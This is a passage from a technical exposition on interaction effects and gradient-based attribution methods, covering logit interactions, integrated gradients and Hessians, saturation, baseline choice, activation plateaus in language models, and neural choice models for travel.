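| Linear | 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.6 | 0.500 |
| Exponential | 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 | 0.400 |
| Logit | odds of 4 × 3/7 ÷ 3/2 = 8/7 | 0.533 |
| Probit | index of 0.842 − 0.524 − 0.253 = 0.064 | 0.525 |

If the true rate is 0.5, a researcher using a linear model will find no interaction, while a researcher using a logit model with a large enough sample will find a significant one. More data cannot resolve their disagreement, because they accept the same four success rates and differ only on which pattern counts as "no interaction".

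The direction of an interaction can also depend on the scale. Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019), in *Stata tip 134*, give an example in which one input raises a probability from 0.05 to 0.10 when a second input is off, and from 0.10 to 0.19 when it is on. The increase is 0.04 larger when the second input is on, so the interaction is positive if we compare differences. It is negative if we compare ratios, because the probability doubles when the second input is off but grows only 1.9 times when it is on. The odds grow 2.11 times in both cases, so there is no interaction if we compare odds ratios. Dow and colleagues recommend reporting both differences and ratios unless theory gives a strong reason to prefer one. Norton also co-wrote the 2003 and 2004 papers, which give less permissive advice.

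### Treatment effects and counterfactuals

The choice of scale matters in practice in difference-in-differences studies, which estimate a policy's effect by comparing a group it covers with a group it does not, before and after it begins. Suppose Grossmann's numbers are employment rates in two towns. Employment falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in the town without the policy and from 0.8 to 0.5 in the town with it. Both falls are 0.3, so the double difference is zero and the policy seems to have had no effect.

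Puhani (2012), in *The treatment effect, the cross difference, and the interaction term*, defines the effect differently. It is the observed outcome minus the outcome that the model predicts for the same town without the policy, which for a logit model means the prediction with the product term removed. In formula form, the effect is

F(b0 + b1 + b2 + b12) − F(b0 + b1 + b2).

The logit model predicts an employment rate of 0.533 without the policy, so the estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.533 = −0.033. The probit model gives −0.025, and the exponential model gives +0.1. Puhani notes in an earlier version of the paper (2008) that this effect always has the same sign as b12, because F is strictly increasing. Here the logit b12 is −0.134. A researcher who wants only the direction of this effect can read it from the coefficient, although Ai and Norton had warned against doing so for the double difference.

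Barkowski (2021), in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences*, reconciles the two formulas. Every difference-in-differences study assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. The effect is the double difference if the researcher assumes parallel trends in the probability, and Puhani's difference if she assumes them in the index. The two assumptions are compatible only if both groups started at the same level or the comparison group did not change. If both towns had started at 0.6, every model in Grossmann's table would have predicted 0.3 for the second town.

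Either assumption can fail. Parallel trends in the probability can imply that a town's probability would have fallen from 0.2 to −0.1, which is impossible. Parallel trends in the index avoid this but depend on the chosen curve. Barkowski suggests using data from before the policy to see which scale shows parallel trends. Dow and colleagues prefer to find a comparison group with a similar starting level, which makes the choice of scale matter less. Researchers are still developing logit versions of the method. Wooldridge's *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections* (2026) includes an option for separate trends in each cohort when the parallel-trends assumption appears to fail.

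An auditor who can run the model does not need to assume any trends, but the two formulas still measure different things. The double difference describes the existing model's counterfactual behaviour by comparing its outputs at four settings of the inputs. Puhani's difference compares the model with an altered copy that has no product term, so it describes what that term contributes.

### One rule, two groups

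Groups that follow the same rule can have different average slopes, as the two logit groups with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.98 did. A regression can then show an interaction that the rule does not contain. Suppose a model's output is x² for everyone, and the values of x are spread evenly around 1 in group A and around 3 in group B. The average slope is 2 in group A and 6 in group B. A linear regression with a product term for x and group membership would give that term a coefficient of 4, even though moving a person between groups without changing x would never change the output.

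In *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, Serrano-Serrat (2026) separates two quantities that researchers often confuse. The first is the difference between the groups' average slopes, with each average taken over that group's own values of x. The second, which he calls the average interactive partial effect, is the difference between the groups' slopes at the same value of x, averaged over the population. For the x² model, the first is 4 and the second is 0. The two are equal if the effect of x is linear in both groups, or if the groups have the same distribution of x.

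His own example concerns extreme temperatures and health. Poor and rich people might respond identically to a given number of very hot or cold days, but poor people experience more of them and so may be on a steeper part of the curve. The difference in average slopes shows who would suffer more from a general increase in extreme temperatures, while comparing the groups at equal exposure shows whether rich people are better protected. Psychologists have tended to defend the comparison at equal exposure, and political scientists the difference in average slopes.

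Serrano-Serrat shows that a linear regression with a product term may estimate neither quantity when effects are nonlinear. He recommends fitting flexible curves, for example with generalised additive models, which add a smooth curve for each input. The comparison at equal values of x is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to know whether a model applies different rules to two groups.

### Interactions in ReLU networks

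A cut-off can create a strong interaction between inputs even when the underlying index has no interaction. Suppose a lender's index is x1 + x2 − 1.5, where x1 and x2 are yes/no inputs, and the lender approves applications with a logit probability of at least 0.5. The last column of the table shows the output of a small neural network, f = 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.5), which passes the same index through a single ReLU unit.

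| Inputs switched on | Index | Probability | Decision | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 only | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 | 1 |
| Double difference | 0 | 0.050 | 1 | 1 |

At (0,0), the gradient of the network's output is (0,0), because the ReLU unit is off. An auditor could check the gradient by switching on x1 alone and then x2 alone, but the output would not change in either case. The auditor would conclude that neither input matters, although switching on both raises the output from 0 to 1.

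The gradient at (1,1) misleads in the other direction. It is (2,2), which suggests that switching off either input would lower the output by 2, but switching off one or both inputs lowers it by only 1.

Second derivatives do not help detect interactions in a ReLU network. The network's graph consists of flat pieces joined along creases. On a flat piece the gradient is constant, so every entry of the Hessian is zero, and at a crease the second derivatives do not exist. In the example, the whole interaction comes from the crease along the line x1 + x2 = 1.5. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining Explanations* that earlier Hessian-based methods therefore cannot find any interactions in ReLU networks.

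An analyst who differentiates a probability instead of a raw score will get non-zero second derivatives, but these can mislead. If a ReLU network's raw score u passes through a logistic curve F, the cross-derivative of the probability with respect to x1 and x2 is the product of u's slope in x1, u's slope in x2, and F''(u). This is the Ai and Norton formula with b12 set to zero. Its curvature comes entirely from the logistic step, so it doesn't show how the network itself combines the inputs.

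### Double differences as a remedy

The double difference finds the interaction in the example with four runs of the model and no derivatives. It works for any model the auditor can run, including decision trees and models that give yes/no decisions. Radean (2023), describing *ginteff*, software for calculating interaction effects, notes that the double difference requires only predictions, whereas the cross-derivative of a complicated model can be intractable. Radean adds that the result refers to stated changes in the inputs, while the cross-derivative refers to an undefined "very small" amount.

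The auditor still has to choose the starting point and the size of the changes. In the ReLU example, raising each input from 0 to 0.5 gives an output of zero in all four runs, because the index only reaches −0.5. Starting from (1,1) and raising each input to 2 also gives a double difference of zero, because all four points lie on the same linear piece. Radean notes that critics often fault finite differences for depending on the starting value, but that derivatives depend on it too.

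An auditor with access to gradients can also compare them at different inputs. The slope for x1 is 0 at (1,0) and 2 at (1,1), so switching on x2 changes it. Janizek and colleagues describe an earlier method for DNA sequences, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, that similarly changes one input and records how the attribution of another changes.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that averages an input's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance that the input moved. The resulting attribution is itself a function of all the inputs. Janizek and colleagues apply the method a second time, to the attribution, in order to measure how much x2 contributed to the attribution of x1. They call the result Integrated Hessians. With a baseline x′, the interaction between x1 and x2 is

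(x1 − x1′)·(x2 − x2′)·∫∫ s·t·H12 ds dt,

where s and t each run from 0 to 1 and H12 is the cross-derivative of f at the point x′ + s·t·(x − x′). The method also gives each input a term for itself. All the terms together add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline.

The formula needs second derivatives, so Janizek and colleagues first replace every ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, (1/k)·ln(1 + e^(ku)), which requires no retraining. A larger k makes the bend sharper and the approximation closer. In the two-input example with k = 10, the cross-derivative is 5 along the line where the ReLU had its crease, 0.13 at (1,1) and almost zero at (0,0). Integrating along the path includes the peak at the crease, which a Hessian at either end would miss or greatly understate.

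Too much smoothing removes the interaction an auditor is looking for. With k = 10, the double difference of the smoothed function is 0.999, almost the same as the original's. With k = 1, it is only 0.455, and the output at (1,0) is 0.95 instead of 0. The auditor should therefore compare the smoothed model's outputs with the original's at the inputs in question before trusting the result.

Janizek and colleagues illustrate integrated Hessians with a network that computes "exclusive or", so its output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on and low otherwise. With a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients gives both inputs the same attributions at (1,1) as at (0,0), because the output is the same at both points. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction at (1,1), which shows that two positive effects have cancelled out. The plain Hessian is zero at all four input combinations because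 the function is flat there.

Integrated Hessians divides one change in output among individual inputs and pairs of inputs, so its terms are not double differences. For f = 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.5), with very light smoothing and a baseline of (0,0), the method splits the output of 1 at (1,1) into 0.284 for each input by itself and 0.216 for each of the two orderings of the pair. Janizek and colleagues interpret an input's own term as its main effect once interactions have been subtracted, but switching on x1 alone changes the output by zero, not 0.284. Even for the pure product f = x1·x2, the method assigns a quarter of the output to each input by itself. This happens because the path moves both inputs together, so the slope for x1 along the way already reflects the rise in x2. An auditor who wants to know what happens when one input changes should run the model with that change.

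Integrated Hessians ranked interactions well in tests where the true interactions were known. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on simulated data with ten inputs, where the outcome was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. They repeated this for five kinds of interaction, including products, maximums and minimums. Integrated Hessians identified the important pairs sooner than the Hessian at the input did. On the task they plot, it beat every competing method except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's joint contribution over subsets of the other inputs and takes far more computation.

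They also used the method on language. DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to classify film reviews, rated "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler network rated it as negative with 97.6% confidence. With Integrated Hessians, they found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the simpler network, such as between "movie" and "bad". This difference is a plausible explanation for the models' disagreement, but it comes from a single sentence. Deleting "not" and "bad" separately and together would test the explanation directly, although some of the shortened sentences would be odd inputs.

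### The cost of many inputs

A model with d inputs has d(d − 1)/2 pairs of inputs. That is 45 pairs for 10 inputs, 124,750 for 500 inputs and 11.3 billion for a 224-by-224 colour image. Calculating every double difference from one starting point takes one run for the starting point, one for each input and one for each pair, or 56 runs for 10 inputs and 125,251 for 500.

Integrated Hessians does much of this work together, because software can compute many second derivatives at once on a graphics processor. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 cases, using networks with 5, 50 and 500 inputs. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with few inputs but became more practical as the number grew. They estimated that the sampled Shapley index would need about 1,000 hours for 500 inputs.

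Heavier smoothing requires less computation, but the analyst is then explaining a function that differs more from the original network. For a network with a single unit, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed along the path for a given error grows at most in proportion to d·k², where k is the sharpness. Doubling k could therefore require four times as many points.

Checking all pairs can still miss an interaction among three inputs. For f = max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), changing any one or two inputs from 0 to 1, starting at (0,0,0), leaves the output at zero, so every double difference from that point is zero. Changing all three raises the output to 1. As Radean explains, calculating a three-way interaction effect requires eight predictions, one for each combination of settings, and 500 inputs contain about 20.7 million groups of three.

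## Saturation, where a decisive input has almost no slope

A model's output saturates when it levels off as an input changes, but that input may still be responsible for nearly all of the output. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993. The slope, 5e^(−5x), is 5 at x = 0 but only 0.034 at x = 1. An analyst who relied on the slope at 1 would expect the output to fall by 0.034 if x returned to 0, but the actual fall is 29 times as large. Including the curvature at 1 raises the estimate only to 0.118, because the curvature is also small there.

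### How units level off

Several standard parts of a neural network can saturate. The logistic sigmoid has slope p(1 − p) at output p, so at an output of 0.99 it shrinks any slope passing through it to about 1% of its size. In a softmax, the slope of a class's probability with respect to its own raw score is also p(1 − p). A ReLU is flat below zero, and a network can use one to create a ceiling. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its slope is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

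Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes saturation in an image classifier. Given a photograph of a fireboat, the network assigned the correct label a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel's slope by its value and adding up the results gives a straight-line estimate of how much probability the network would lose if the image turned black. That estimate was only 0.000046. When the researchers gradually dimmed the image, the probability stayed nearly constant until the brightness fell to about 20% of the original. The slopes also highlighted an area below a bridge instead of the boat.

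### When either of two inputs is enough

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate saturation with the function y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At (1,1), y is 1 and the gradient is (0,0). Setting either input to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. The zero gradient and the unchanged outputs are correct, since either input alone is enough to keep y at 1. The only mistake would be to conclude that neither input matters. The double difference across the four on/off settings is −1, which shows that the inputs interact.

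Shrikumar and colleagues designed an attribution method, DeepLIFT, for such cases. It compares the network's values at the actual input with its values at a reference input, here (0,0). The sum inside the ReLU, 1 − x1 − x2, is 1 at the reference and −1 at (1,1), a change of −2. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. DeepLIFT replaces the ReLU's slope of 0 with the ratio of these changes, 0.5, and then multiplies backwards through the network, as backpropagation does. The factors are −1 for the minus sign before the ReLU, 0.5 for the ReLU, and −1 for the input's weight, and their product is 0.5. Multiplying this by each input's change of 1 gives each input a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole change in y.

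DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass once the network's values at the two inputs are known, but its scores can depend on how an engineer wrote the function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

- max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
- max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

Both networks give the same output for every input. At (3,1), with a reference of (0,0), that output is 1, but DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Derivatives do not depend on how a network computes its output, because they follow the chain rule, but the chain rule does not hold in general for ratios of finite changes.

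### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by using only the slopes of the function as a whole. The baseline x′ is usually an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. Each input's score is its average slope along the straight line from x′ to the actual input x, times the distance that it moved:

score for input i = (xi − xi′) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi dα,

where α, the fraction of the way along the line, runs from 0 to 1 and the slope is the one at the point x′ + α(x − x′).

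On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), Shrikumar and colleagues' function has the value y = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α) at the point (α, α). The slope with respect to x1 is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Since x1 changes by 1 along the line, its score is 0.5. The same calculation gives x2 a score of 0.5.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Each small step along the line changes the output by each input's slope times the distance that input moves, summed over all inputs, and these changes add up to f(x) − f(x′). When only one input differs from the baseline, its score is therefore the finite difference.

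In practice, software averages the slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output. For 1 − e^(−5x), the true change from x = 0 to x = 1 is 0.993. Averaging the slopes at 5 evenly spaced points ending at x = 1 gives 0.578, while 20 points give 0.874 and 100 give 0.969.

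Other paths from the baseline to the input also give complete scores, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other researchers found counterexamples to their broader claims about uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note these counterexamples in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and give four corrected sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

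Attribution scores can satisfy completeness without showing what would happen if an input changed. The table compares the function above, where either input alone is enough, with max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), where both are needed.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one input | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at (1,1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
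| Integrated gradients at (1,1) | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

Removing one input from (1,1) leaves the first function's output unchanged and lowers the second's to zero, but both functions get the same scores. DeepLIFT also gives each input 0.5 in both cases.

An input can score zero even when removing it would reduce the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x1 the full score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, although setting either input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Averaging each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs could be changed from baseline to their actual values gives them 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. A version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately also gives 0.5 each.

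Shrikumar and colleagues tested these methods on simulated DNA, where one of the network's tasks was to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Integrated gradients, slope times input and DeepLIFT's basic rule all sometimes missed the relevance of one pattern, and using the modified DeepLIFT in the network's final layers corrected this. They also used each method to choose which pixels to erase when turning one handwritten digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as slope times input, which suggests that saturation was uncommon in that network.

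### Flat stretches of the path

The usual argument for integrated gradients is that it captures the part of the path where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, using three image classifiers and 2,500 images. They split each path at the point where the raw score had completed 90% of its change, then calculated the attributions from each part separately and compared their overall sizes.

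| Network | Average position of the split | Size of late scores relative to early ones |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

In all three networks, the flat part contributed more to the final map than the part where the output rose. By completeness, the scores from the flat part add up to only 10% of the change in output, but they include large positive and negative values that mostly cancel out. The two parts also produced different maps. In Inception-v3, the cosine similarity between them was 0.26, where 1 means the same pattern. The full map had a similarity of 0.88 to the map from the flat part and 0.63 to the map from the rising part.

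Miglani and colleagues propose keeping only the early part of the path, a method they call Split IG. To compare methods, they blanked out pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the highest-ranked and the other with the lowest-ranked, and measured the gap between the two output curves. A larger gap means a better ranking. Split IG increased the gap by 11% to 17%, and its scores changed less when they added noise to the image. The test somewhat favours Split IG because it blanks pixels to the same all-zero values that the path starts from.

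Discarding the late slopes can also remove real information, because an output that is flat along the path may be steep in other directions. For example, add 3(x1 − x2) to the function where either input is enough. The two inputs are equal along the path, so the added term doesn't change the output there. At (1,1), however, setting x1 to 0 now lowers the output by 3, and setting x2 to 0 raises it by 3. Integrated gradients gives scores of 3.5 and −2.5, which are much closer to these effects than Split IG's 1.8 and −0.9. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path and comparing the two sets of scores.

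### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can change every score. In the function where either input is enough, a baseline of (1,0) instead of (0,0) gives both inputs a score of zero at (1,1), because the output is already 1 at the baseline. Any input that equals its baseline value scores zero, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the model relies on it being black.

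Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images by changing only the constants in the first layer. The two networks had the same predictions and gradients for every digit. But integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different maps for them, because zero meant black for the first and white for the second. Using a black image as the baseline for both removed the difference.

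They then shifted the pixels by a pattern based on a drawing of a cat and adjusted the constants to compensate. The predictions again stayed the same, but the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit, even with a baseline that set every pixel to the darkest value in the data. Shifting the baseline by the same pattern would have restored the original scores, so the error came from the rule for choosing the baseline. An auditor who does not know how a developer prepared the inputs could easily make the same mistake.

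Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because an image of a different object can also have one. For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of each word, although no actual word has that vector.

Researchers have proposed many repairs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey based on searches that ended in April 2025, lists paths that adapt to the model, paths that go from a blurred image to a sharp one, and paths defined by a generative model. Another repair averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. This avoids depending on one arbitrary baseline, but the scores then explain the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baselines. In the function where either input is enough, averaging over all four on/off settings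 as baselines gives each input 0.125 at (1,1). The scores add up to 0.25, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.75.

None of these repairs fully solves the problem. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they cite an impossibility theorem showing that no method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution. For an auditor, the most useful baseline is often a specific alternative, such as the same applicant without the disputed debt. But the auditor can then run the model on that alternative and measure the total change in output directly.

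### Which output to explain

Saturation also depends on which output the analyst explains. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid applied to x1 + x2, with a reference of (0,0), where the output is 0.5. At (50,0) the output is almost exactly 1, and DeepLIFT gives x1 a score of 0.5. At (100,100) the output is still almost 1, so the two inputs split the same change of 0.5 and x1's score falls to 0.25, even though x1 has doubled. They therefore recommend explaining the value before the sigmoid or softmax, which does not level off.

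However, raw scores contain information that has no effect on the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every class's raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Softmax turns the addition into a factor of e^g(x) in both the numerator and the denominator, which cancels. But the gradient of each raw score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

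For example, suppose class A has a raw score of 2x1 and class B has a raw score of 0. Adding 10x2 to both changes the gradient of A's raw score from (2,0) to (2,10). An analyst would conclude that x2 is five times as important as x1, even though x2 has no effect on any probability. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in VGG-19. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heatmaps based on raw scores highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

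Raw-score gradients of ordinary networks usually look more sensible than this. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because raw scores also reflect how typical an image is of its class. When they trained a network to capture typicality better, its gradient maps became clearer, but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. A clear map may therefore show what a class looks like instead of how the network distinguishes it from other classes. They recommend measuring how altered pixels affect probabilities or accuracy, not raw scores.

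The difference between two classes' raw scores avoids both problems. Any function added to both scores cancels out, and the softmax does not flatten the difference. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so its sign shows which class is more probable. In the example, the difference is 2x1 before and after the change.

| Output | Does softmax flatten it? | Does adding g(x) to every raw score change it? |
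|---|---|---|
| Probability | Yes | No |
| Raw score | No | Yes |
| Difference between raw scores | No | No |

With more than two classes, the analyst has to compare the chosen class with one other class or with a combination of the others. The log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), compare it with all the others together. Shrikumar and colleagues instead subtract the average contribution across all classes, which also cancels any term common to all the raw scores.

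Using log odds instead of probability does not remove saturation earlier in the network. The slope of the log odds is the slope of the probability divided by p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is 0.000039 for the fireboat image. The estimated fall of 0.000046 in probability therefore becomes an estimated fall of about 1.2 in log odds. The image's log odds were 10.2, and the probability for a black image is close to zero, so the actual fall was more than 10.2. The log-odds estimate is much better, but it still accounts for less than 12% of the change.

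*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that published attribution methods often leave unclear which output they explain. In its tests, methods that average gradients along a path did better on raw scores, while the results for plain gradients fluctuated. A benchmark result for one output therefore does not show how well a method explains another output.

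### Flat regions inside language models

Saturation also affects the values inside language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that small changes to these numbers in GPT-2 had little effect on later layers. They called the flat regions activation plateaus.

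Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the effect in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. They then moved from A's activation to B's in small steps along a straight line, ran the remaining layers at each step, and measured how far the final activation had moved from its value for prompt A.

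For prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. The slope at A therefore gave little sign that moving all the way to B would change the predicted next word. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a stable region. However, they divided each curve by its final value, so the shape of a curve does not show how large the change was.

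Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. Untrained models had almost straight curves. A typical path between two prompts seemed to cross one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off. The stable regions are therefore much larger than the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

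Real activations seem to be special in having plateaus around them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from components that a separate network had learned to extract, and found that these activations lacked such plateaus. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) later offered a general explanation of where plateaus emerge in a model.

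One theory is that plateaus correct errors. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the concepts interfere with one another, and the model has to suppress this interference while still responding to real signals. If the theory is right, the model should be more sensitive to directions that represent concepts than to other directions. Heimersheim and Mendel reported early evidence for this in GPT-2, but according to a later note on their post, the evidence is less certain because the comparison with random directions may have been unfair.

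Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a stricter test on six models, including Gemma-2-9B, where they did find plateaus. They estimated concept directions from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated an early activation towards one concept direction, or towards a mixture of two, until the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. They described the results with the equation

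(a/A)^q + (b/B)^q = 1,

where a and b are the amounts of each direction in the mixture when it reaches the threshold, and A and B are the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. If q is 2, mixtures are as effective as single directions after adjusting for A and B. If q is greater than 2, mixtures need a larger push. In Gemma-2-9B, the average q was 2.42 for concept directions, compared with 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired activations.

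When q is 2.42 and A equals B, an equal mixture needs a push about 6% larger than a single direction does, so the preference for concept directions, though consistent, is small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their estimated directions are imperfect, which would make the measured preference weaker than the true one. They also acknowledge that plateaus might reflect a general robustness learned in training. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high q did not reliably find concepts.

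In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped the boundaries between flat regions in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models. They moved activations around a circle and measured how fast the output of several later layers changed at each angle. Pairs of real activations usually lay in separate flat regions, with a stretch of rapid change between them. Artificial activations with the same averages and correlations tended to share one flat region. The peak rate of change between two activations alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with high accuracy.

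Finlayson and colleagues used these maps to improve steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. To make Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese, they adjusted the vector's strength for each token so that the activation landed where the output changed most slowly in the neighbouring region. On web text not used for tuning, the model's most likely next token was Chinese in 77.9% of cases, compared with 74.8% with the best fixed strength and 82.4% with the ideal strength for each token. This modest improvement came from measuring slopes along the whole path, since the slope at the original activation would not have shown where the next region was.

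## Jagged functions and the choice of step size

A jagged function can have a large slope that is correct but reflects a variation too small to matter. This is the opposite of the problem with saturated functions, whose slope can be almost zero where the input matters a great deal. In the earlier example, f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x), the slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which cycles between 11 and −9 each time x increases by 0.0063. The slope is negative at about 47% of points, yet raising x by 1 always raises the output by between 0.99 and 1.01.

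| Step from x = 0 | Change in output | Change divided by step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 10.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.0094 | 9.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.0949 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.0083 | 1.01 |

The slope of 11 at x = 0 is accurate only for steps well below 0.001. Over a longer step h, the wrinkle adds or subtracts at most 0.02 from the change in the function's value, so the average rate of change is within 0.02/h of the trend. To estimate the trend to within 5%, an analyst needs a step of at least 0.4.

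### Networks trained on travel choices

Transport planners use slopes to estimate how travellers respond to prices. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, tried to get these estimates from neural networks. Their data came from a 2017 survey in Singapore, in which 2,073 people chose between walking, public transport, ride sharing, driving and an autonomous vehicle in several hypothetical scenarios. The 8,418 usable observations each had 25 inputs, such as driving cost, travel time and income. Wang and colleagues trained the same five-layer network 100 times on the same data, so the networks differed only because of randomness in training. On average, they were 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a multinomial logit model.

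Wang and colleagues then varied the cost of driving while holding the other inputs at their means. In one network, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In another, almost as accurate, the probability rose steeply once the cost passed $25, where there were few observations. They also trained 100 networks with randomly chosen depths, widths and other settings. Some of these had flat curves, so judging by their slopes, cost seemed to make no difference.

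For the first network, they report a peak slope of about 6.5 percentage points per dollar. They attribute the gap between this and the plotted fall to the difference between point and arc elasticities. But a fall of 88.8 points over $2 requires a slope of at least 44.4 points per dollar somewhere in that range, so the two figures cannot be in the same units.

Irregular slopes distort ratios most. The value of time, which planners use to decide whether a faster road is worth building, is the slope for travel time divided by the slope for cost. If an extra hour lowers the probability of driving by 0.2 and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.01, the value of time is $20 an hour. If the extra dollar lowers it by only 0.001, the value is $200 an hour, and if the extra dollar raises it by 0.001, the value is −$200 an hour. Across the 100 networks, the estimates varied enormously and some were negative.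 Within a single network, the median was a plausible $27 an hour, but a sizeable share of individuals had negative values.

Averaging over the 100 networks fixed much of this. The average curve fell most between $5 and $20 and rose only slightly above $25. The average predicted share of driving was 46.9%, close to the true 44.5%, whereas the logit model predicted 68.6%. The average effect of each mode's own cost and travel time also had the expected sign, although the standard deviation across networks was usually larger than the average itself. Above $20, however, the average curve for public transport still wrongly fell as driving became more expensive, even though people who give up driving should be more likely to take a bus or train.

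An average over networks is useful for learning about travellers, but it can hide the behaviour of the one network a company uses. A $2 step reveals the fall between $7 and $9, whereas it would smooth away a wrinkle like the one in x + 0.01·sin(1000x). If that network set fares, the fall would affect its customers.

### Penalising slopes with the wrong sign

Developers can also try to prevent irregular slopes during training. In *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024) added a penalty to the training objective whenever raising a travel mode's cost or travel time increased its predicted probability at a training point. They tested the method on travel surveys from Chicago and London. They measured regularity as the share of travellers whose probability of choosing a mode falls when its cost rises, calculated with finite differences.

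The table gives averages over ten networks. The "costly trips" rows come from a harder test, in which the networks were trained on cheaper trips and predicted the most expensive fifth.

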